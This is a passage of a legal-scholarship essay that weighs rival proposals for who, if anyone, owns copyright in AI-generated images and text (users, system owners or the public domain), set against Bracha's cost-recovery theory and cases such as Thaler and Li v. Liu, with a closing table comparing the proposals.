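Someone making a hybrid work can't yet rely on the narrow view of the derivative right. Bracha complains that courts have extended the right to a trivia game about a television show and a chip that sped up arcade games. Other courts have come close to his position, including one that in 2017 compared retelling a story in another medium to translating or filming it. Even if every court adopted his view, that would only remove an obstacle and would not supply a human author for an output that lacks one.

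### Desert and fair distribution

Someone might object that ownership should depend on what people deserve rather than on their costs. Bracha accepts that creators may deserve a reward for their effort and sacrifice beyond their costs, but he doubts that they deserve the full social value of their work, because they can't take credit for all of it. On this view, a person who typed one line and got a very popular picture deserves very little, while Allen, who wrote hundreds of prompts, deserves more. Allen can't make that argument in court because of *Feist*, but the decision doesn't refute it as a moral claim.

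Other theories justify copyright on the ground that a work embodies its maker's personality. They give little support to a claim by someone who typed a one-line prompt, because she put almost nothing of herself into the picture. Bracha doubts that such theories can justify broad rights for anyone, because copyright is an economic right that its owner can sell, which makes it a poor way to protect something so personal.

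Fairness between groups is harder to deal with. Bracha and Syed set out principles they think most theories of distributive justice share. One gives extra weight to people who are badly off through no fault of their own. Another takes account of people's responsibility for their choices about work and leisure. They warn that concern for the poor does not automatically favour weaker copyright, because poor readers also lose when authors stop writing. That warning matters less for 10-cent images, which people will make even without copyright. Free use helps those who can't afford licences, while copyright would mostly benefit whoever could pay to generate the most images.

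Illustrators who lose work to AI have a stronger claim, since many of them will be worse off through no fault of their own. In 2014 Bracha and Syed rejected the view that copyright should ignore distribution. They thought lawmakers could consider who gains and loses from copyright's own rules, though they did not expect copyright to correct inequality in general. Ten years later Bracha wanted policies other than copyright to deal with creators' lost income.

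The two positions are compatible, because a rule about whether AI output gets copyright can be a poor remedy for unemployment and still affect incomes in ways that lawmakers ought to weigh. A defender of the human-authorship requirement could therefore use Bracha's earlier work to argue that illustrators' losses should count, though the magazine example suggests that the requirement would not prevent many of those losses.

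## Other scholars' proposals for AI-generated material

Scholars have proposed giving the rights in AI output to the person who prompts the system, to whoever owns the system, or to nobody. Bracha has not taken sides among these proposals, so readers can only infer what his theory implies about each.

### The user

In *Allocating Ownership Rights in Computer-Generated Works* (1986), Pamela Samuelson argued that the user of a program that generates music or stories has the strongest claim to own them, because the user "most immediately and directly causes" them to exist. She saw no sense in giving rights to the machine, which needs no incentive to produce anything. Much later, she told the Copyright Office that a detailed enough prompt should make its writer the author. In *AI, Copyright, and Pseudo Art*, Motoarcă (2024) quotes both 1986 arguments, rejecting the one for users and accepting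 the one against machines.

Samuelson's rule is easy to apply because somebody always starts the program, but causing a picture to exist is different from supplying its expression. A person who commissions a portrait causes it to exist, yet the painter is its author. Motoarcă asked ChatGPT for a titled short story of no more than 150 words and got one about a girl who finds an old piano. He had specified nothing about the girl or the piano, and thought he had contributed less than either ChatGPT or its programmers. Bracha's theory gives little support to making such a user the owner, since he has almost no cost to recover.

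Asay (2026), in *Artificial Creators*, asks more of the user. He would credit a person who conceives of a work and directs its making, even if AI does much of the expressive work, at least to the extent of that person's creative contribution. His model is patent law, where the US Patent and Trademark Office doesn't accept machines as inventors either, but lets people use AI heavily as long as a human conceived the invention. Asay thinks copyright should move in that direction, since copyright in photography and film already depends on human control, not on who or what carried out the mechanics.

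The comparison with patents has a problem. It makes sense to ask who thought of an invention because that is what a patent protects, but copyright protects expression, which a prompter may not have supplied. Asay answers that the Copyright Office's position doesn't follow from this distinction. Much of his argument still depends on what he means by "extent". If a user thinks of a lighthouse keeper playing chess with a seal, and the system chooses the faces, the light and the composition, her contribution could be counted as most of the picture or very little of it.

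Asay's proposal fits Bracha's theory better than Samuelson's does, because directing the creation of a picture takes time that someone who copies it saves. A right in the conception itself would conflict with the spillovers principle, under which anyone may use the idea of the chess-playing seal.

Chinese courts have tried something similar. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (Elmahjub, 2025) describes *Li v. Liu* (2023), in which the Beijing Internet Court protected an image because the plaintiff had used more than 150 prompts and made further adjustments. In March 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because she could not document her creative choices or generate the same pictures again. A rule like this favors users who keep good records, and they aren't necessarily the most creative ones.

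### The system's owner or its user

Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and colleagues supported Thaler's 2025 petition to the Supreme Court in *Brief of Amici Curiae*. They proposed treating an AI system like an employee under the work-made-for-hire doctrine, so that the copyright would go to a person or company even though no human had created the work.

They assign ownership and responsibility to the "end-users or owners" of AI systems but don't settle which. Thaler built, owned and ran the Creativity Machine, so the choice made no difference in his case. It would matter a great deal to Midjourney's customers. If the system's owner takes priority, Midjourney could own every picture its customers generate, unless its terms of service gave the rights away.

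Other passages support both readings. The professors compare the user to a photographer or film director, and they praise an Arkansas statute that recognises a prompter's ownership of original output. They also cite the UK and five other jurisdictions that give the copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the necessary arrangements for it. But when they describe who loses under the current rule, they mention people who program their own systems and assemble their own data.

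Alternatively, they argue that an AI can count as the author when it does the "lion's share" of the work. They cite *Rearden v. Walt Disney* (2018) for the idea that a program's copyright may extend to its output, which would favour whoever owns the program rather than the program itself.

The professors' main reason is that without copyright, free riders can exploit work that others invested in, and creators and companies may move to countries with better protection. They add that an owner would have to answer for infringing output, and so would use AI more carefully. The evidence of harm is weak. The professors report that core copyright industries added $3.37 trillion to the US economy in 2023, but this doesn't show that anyone earns less because AI output lacks protection. They also say that no work made using AI appears to have been granted copyright in the US, although the Copyright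 Office had already registered hundreds of them.

Judge Millett had already given the main legal answer to the professors' proposal, that a work made for hire must first be a work of authorship. Motoarcă also argues that under the Constitution only an actual author can be a work's first owner, so the hiring rule can't make up for the lack of an author. He thinks developers are poor candidates for authorship because they build the system without any particular story or picture in mind. Since the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case, the proposal would need support from Congress or another appeals court.

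Bracha's theory suggests that neither developers who charge for access nor users who generate cheap images need this protection. Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues make a stronger case when they mention works that need a lot of capital, such as an expensive machine-made film.

### Nobody

Daniel Gervais, whose comparison with a gallery visitor the Copyright Office used, addressed the question in *The Machine as Author* (2020), before ChatGPT existed. He concludes that anything that doesn't result from human creative choices belongs to the public domain. He points out that a system trained on pop songs can identify the features that make songs popular and use them to generate new ones. The programmer can switch the machine off or change its code, but Gervais doubts that this control makes the programmer an author, any more than a master is the author of a pupil's work.

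His rule is clear when a machine works alone but harder to apply when a person and a machine work together, because it requires deciding which human choices shaped the work and which only started the machine. Bracha's theory usually reaches the same conclusion about output that is cheap to produce, but based on the cost of production rather than on who made the choices.

Blaszczyk (2023), in *Impossibility of Emergent Works' Protection in U.S. and EU Copyright Law*, argues that copyright in emergent works is impossible, whether or not it would be a good idea. Emergent works are output that looks creative but that nobody can trace directly to a human source. Copyright protects original expression, and he defines expression as what an author makes of an idea. Without an author there is no expression, and so no originality and no work. He thinks AI output is like a landscape, which belongs to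 no one until a photographer makes creative choices about it.

The conclusion follows if you accept that definition of expression. British law has protected computer-generated works since 1988, so copyright can exist without a human author, but Blaszczyk limits his claim to the US and the EU. His argument also settles only the easy case. He accepts that when a person sets a system going, the question is whether that person did enough to be the author, and calling a picture emergent assumes that they did not.

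Someone who follows Bracha would have trouble accepting Blaszczyk's definition, since what Bracha calls expressive doesn't depend on who made it.

Elmahjub puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants protection, because he regards the public domain as the default and copyright as an exception. He then tests three justifications for making the exception:

- **Incentives.** The machine needs none, and the prompter has contributed little to the expression.
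- **Labour.** The prompter works at steering the system, much as a client directs a commissioned artist, and does not make the expression.
- **Personality.** A statistical process produces the final form, so the result doesn't embody the user's will.

He would protect a person's own edits and arrangements but not the raw output. He also opposes a weaker special right for AI output, because people would still have to find out who owned each work, possibly for billions of works.

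Much of Elmahjub's argument rests on his view that randomness breaks the causal link between what the user intends and what the system produces. That view may rule out authorship in too many cases. Grimmelmann (2016), in *There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work*, describes a composer who chooses notes by rolling dice under a scheme she devised, and he finds her a perfectly plausible copyright owner. Elmahjub needs to explain why the dice don't break the link too. He could say that the composer devised her scheme, whereas a Midjourney user did not design Midjourney.

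Elmahjub's starting point is the closest to Bracha's, since both expect owners to justify excluding others. They disagree about expensive machine-made output, such as a film, which Elmahjub would leave unprotected because a machine made the expressive choices.

Motoarcă also concludes that AI-generated material belongs in the public domain, though his argument is unusual. He reads the case law as defining an author either as the person who brings a work into being or, when several people are involved, as the one who controls how it takes shape. He thinks ChatGPT fits both definitions for his short story, and he says most English speakers would call it false if he or the programmers claimed to have written it.

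Motoarcă then gives two reasons for leaving the story unprotected for now. One is Samuelson's point that machines need no incentive, and the other is that AI output is "pseudo art". He takes from the philosopher Arthur Danto the idea that Andy Warhol's Brillo boxes, which looked like ordinary soap-pad cartons, were art because of their place in the history of art. He thinks a ChatGPT poem belongs to no tradition, so nobody can say how original it is. He accepts that attitudes may change as AI changes.

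The second reason is hard to reconcile with copyright law, which protects computer programs and circus posters whether or not they are art. Motoarcă ties his test to the constitutional aim of promoting progress, but most holiday snapshots get copyright even though they contribute nothing to the history of art. His point about incentives fits Bracha's theory, but that theory has no counterpart to his idea of pseudo art.

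### Two challenges to the sorting

Grimmelmann thinks it is a mistake to look for one rule about computer-generated works. A screenwriter using Microsoft Word and someone who presses the space bar to play an animation of fireworks are both using a computer. The screenwriter owns the screenplay, but the other person owns nothing because, in words Grimmelmann quotes from Samuelson, the program "would have generated the same output no matter which human user" had run it.

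Using chance to create works is not new either. A dice game published in 1792, and doubtfully attributed to Mozart, let people compose minuets at home, and nobody considered the dice the author. When one person writes a program and another uses it, Grimmelmann finds six possible results. The programmer may own everything, or she may own only the parts taken from her work, with the user's unauthorised additions left unprotected. The two may own separate parts, or they may share the whole. The user may own everything, or nobody may own anything. A court has to compare the program, the user's input and the result to decide which applies.

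Elmahjub wrongly lists Grimmelmann among those who would place raw AI output in the public domain. Grimmelmann denies that the computer is an author, but only one of his six results leaves the whole work without an owner.

Grimmelmann's method is difficult to use on an image generator, since a picture may resemble neither the program's code nor the words of the prompt. He gives a practical argument for letting the dice-rolling composer own the chance elements too, which is that nobody else claims them and anyone can roll again. But he says this argument fails when one person designs the process and another runs it, as with Midjourney. Like Bracha, he dislikes special rules for new technology. But Grimmelmann looks for whose expression is in the work, while Bracha's theory also requires a reason to protect it.

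Cooper (2025), in *The AI Authorship Distraction*, has a more practical objection. Cooper, a musician who uses AI tools, imagines a band that meets every week to play with these tools. Months later the members find a folder of good songs, but no one remembers which ones a machine generated, which ones they played themselves and which are a mixture, so they can't truthfully give the Copyright Office that information. Cooper would accept the stated human author of anything that is plainly an original literary or artistic work.

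He argues that people will hide their AI use if admitting it means losing their rights, a danger that Samuelson foresaw in 1986. The band could also play a generated song again by hand, which adds labour but no creativity and might still earn a copyright. The AI company Invoke registered its picture *A Single Piece of American Cheese* only after it sent the Copyright Office a sped-up video of the picture being made, and few artists film themselves at work.

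Detection doesn't solve the problem either. Watermark detectors sometimes flag human work, and people can fool them. Cooper cites an experiment in which checking text against a log of past output caught 80% to 97% of paraphrased AI text and wrongly flagged 1% of human text. At that error rate, half a million human-made works a year would produce 5,000 false alarms. Developers would also have to keep a record of everything their systems generate.

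Copyright has always depended on facts that officials can't see, though. Nobody audits novelists for copying, but copying still matters when evidence of it emerges. Evidence of AI use emerges too, as it did when the press covered Jason Allen's prize. Cooper's evidence is a good reason to expect uneven enforcement, but it doesn't show that the distinction is pointless.

He acknowledges that his own rule has a problem of scale, since someone could generate songs by the million and wait to sue anyone who writes a similar one. He suggests that courts should require closer similarity before finding infringement. Under Bracha's theory, this narrower right would be an improvement, but many people with no costs to recover would still receive it.

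### One image under each proposal

The proposals would give different rights to a woman who subscribes to a company's image generator, enters 400 prompts over three weeks, and publishes the last picture without editing it.

| Proposal | Likely owner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Samuelson | The user | She caused the picture to exist |
| Asay | The user, at least in part | She conceived and directed it |
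| Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues | The user or the company | They do not choose between them |
| Gervais | The user or nobody | It depends on whether the picture results from her creative choices |
| Blaszczyk | The user or nobody | It depends on whether she did enough |
| Elmahjub | Nobody | The system determined the final expression |
| Motoarcă | Nobody, for now | The AI is the author but should not get a copyright |
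| Grimmelmann | Any of them, or nobody | A court must compare program, prompts and picture |
| Cooper | The user | She is the stated human author |

A shop would need her permission to print the picture on T-shirts under Samuelson's or Cooper's rule, and might need the company's permission under the professors' proposal. Under Elmahjub's proposal, copyright would not prevent the shop from printing it.

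Elmahjub and Cooper would give the same answers if she had typed one prompt instead of 400. The other 399 prompts matter most to Asay, and could matter to Gervais, Blaszczyk and Grimmelmann, because their answers depend on what she contributed. The extra prompts also matter under Bracha's theory, for the same reason that Allen's time did.

Motoarcă explains most fully why so many prompts might not make someone an author. In *Lindsay v. R.M.S. Titanic* (1999), a court accepted that Lindsay, a director, could be the author of underwater film of the wreck even though others operated the cameras. He had given the crew storyboards and specific instructions about camera angles, and he knew how underwater filming worked. Kashtanova had mostly text to work with on *Zarya of the Dawn* and could not predict what Midjourney would do with it.

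Motoarcă overstates the contrast when he says that Midjourney responds only to text, because he reports elsewhere in the article that users can also supply images. He also accepts that control is a matter of degree and that a user could in principle have enough of it. If the woman's generator had taken her sketches and followed them closely, she might be the author under his own test.
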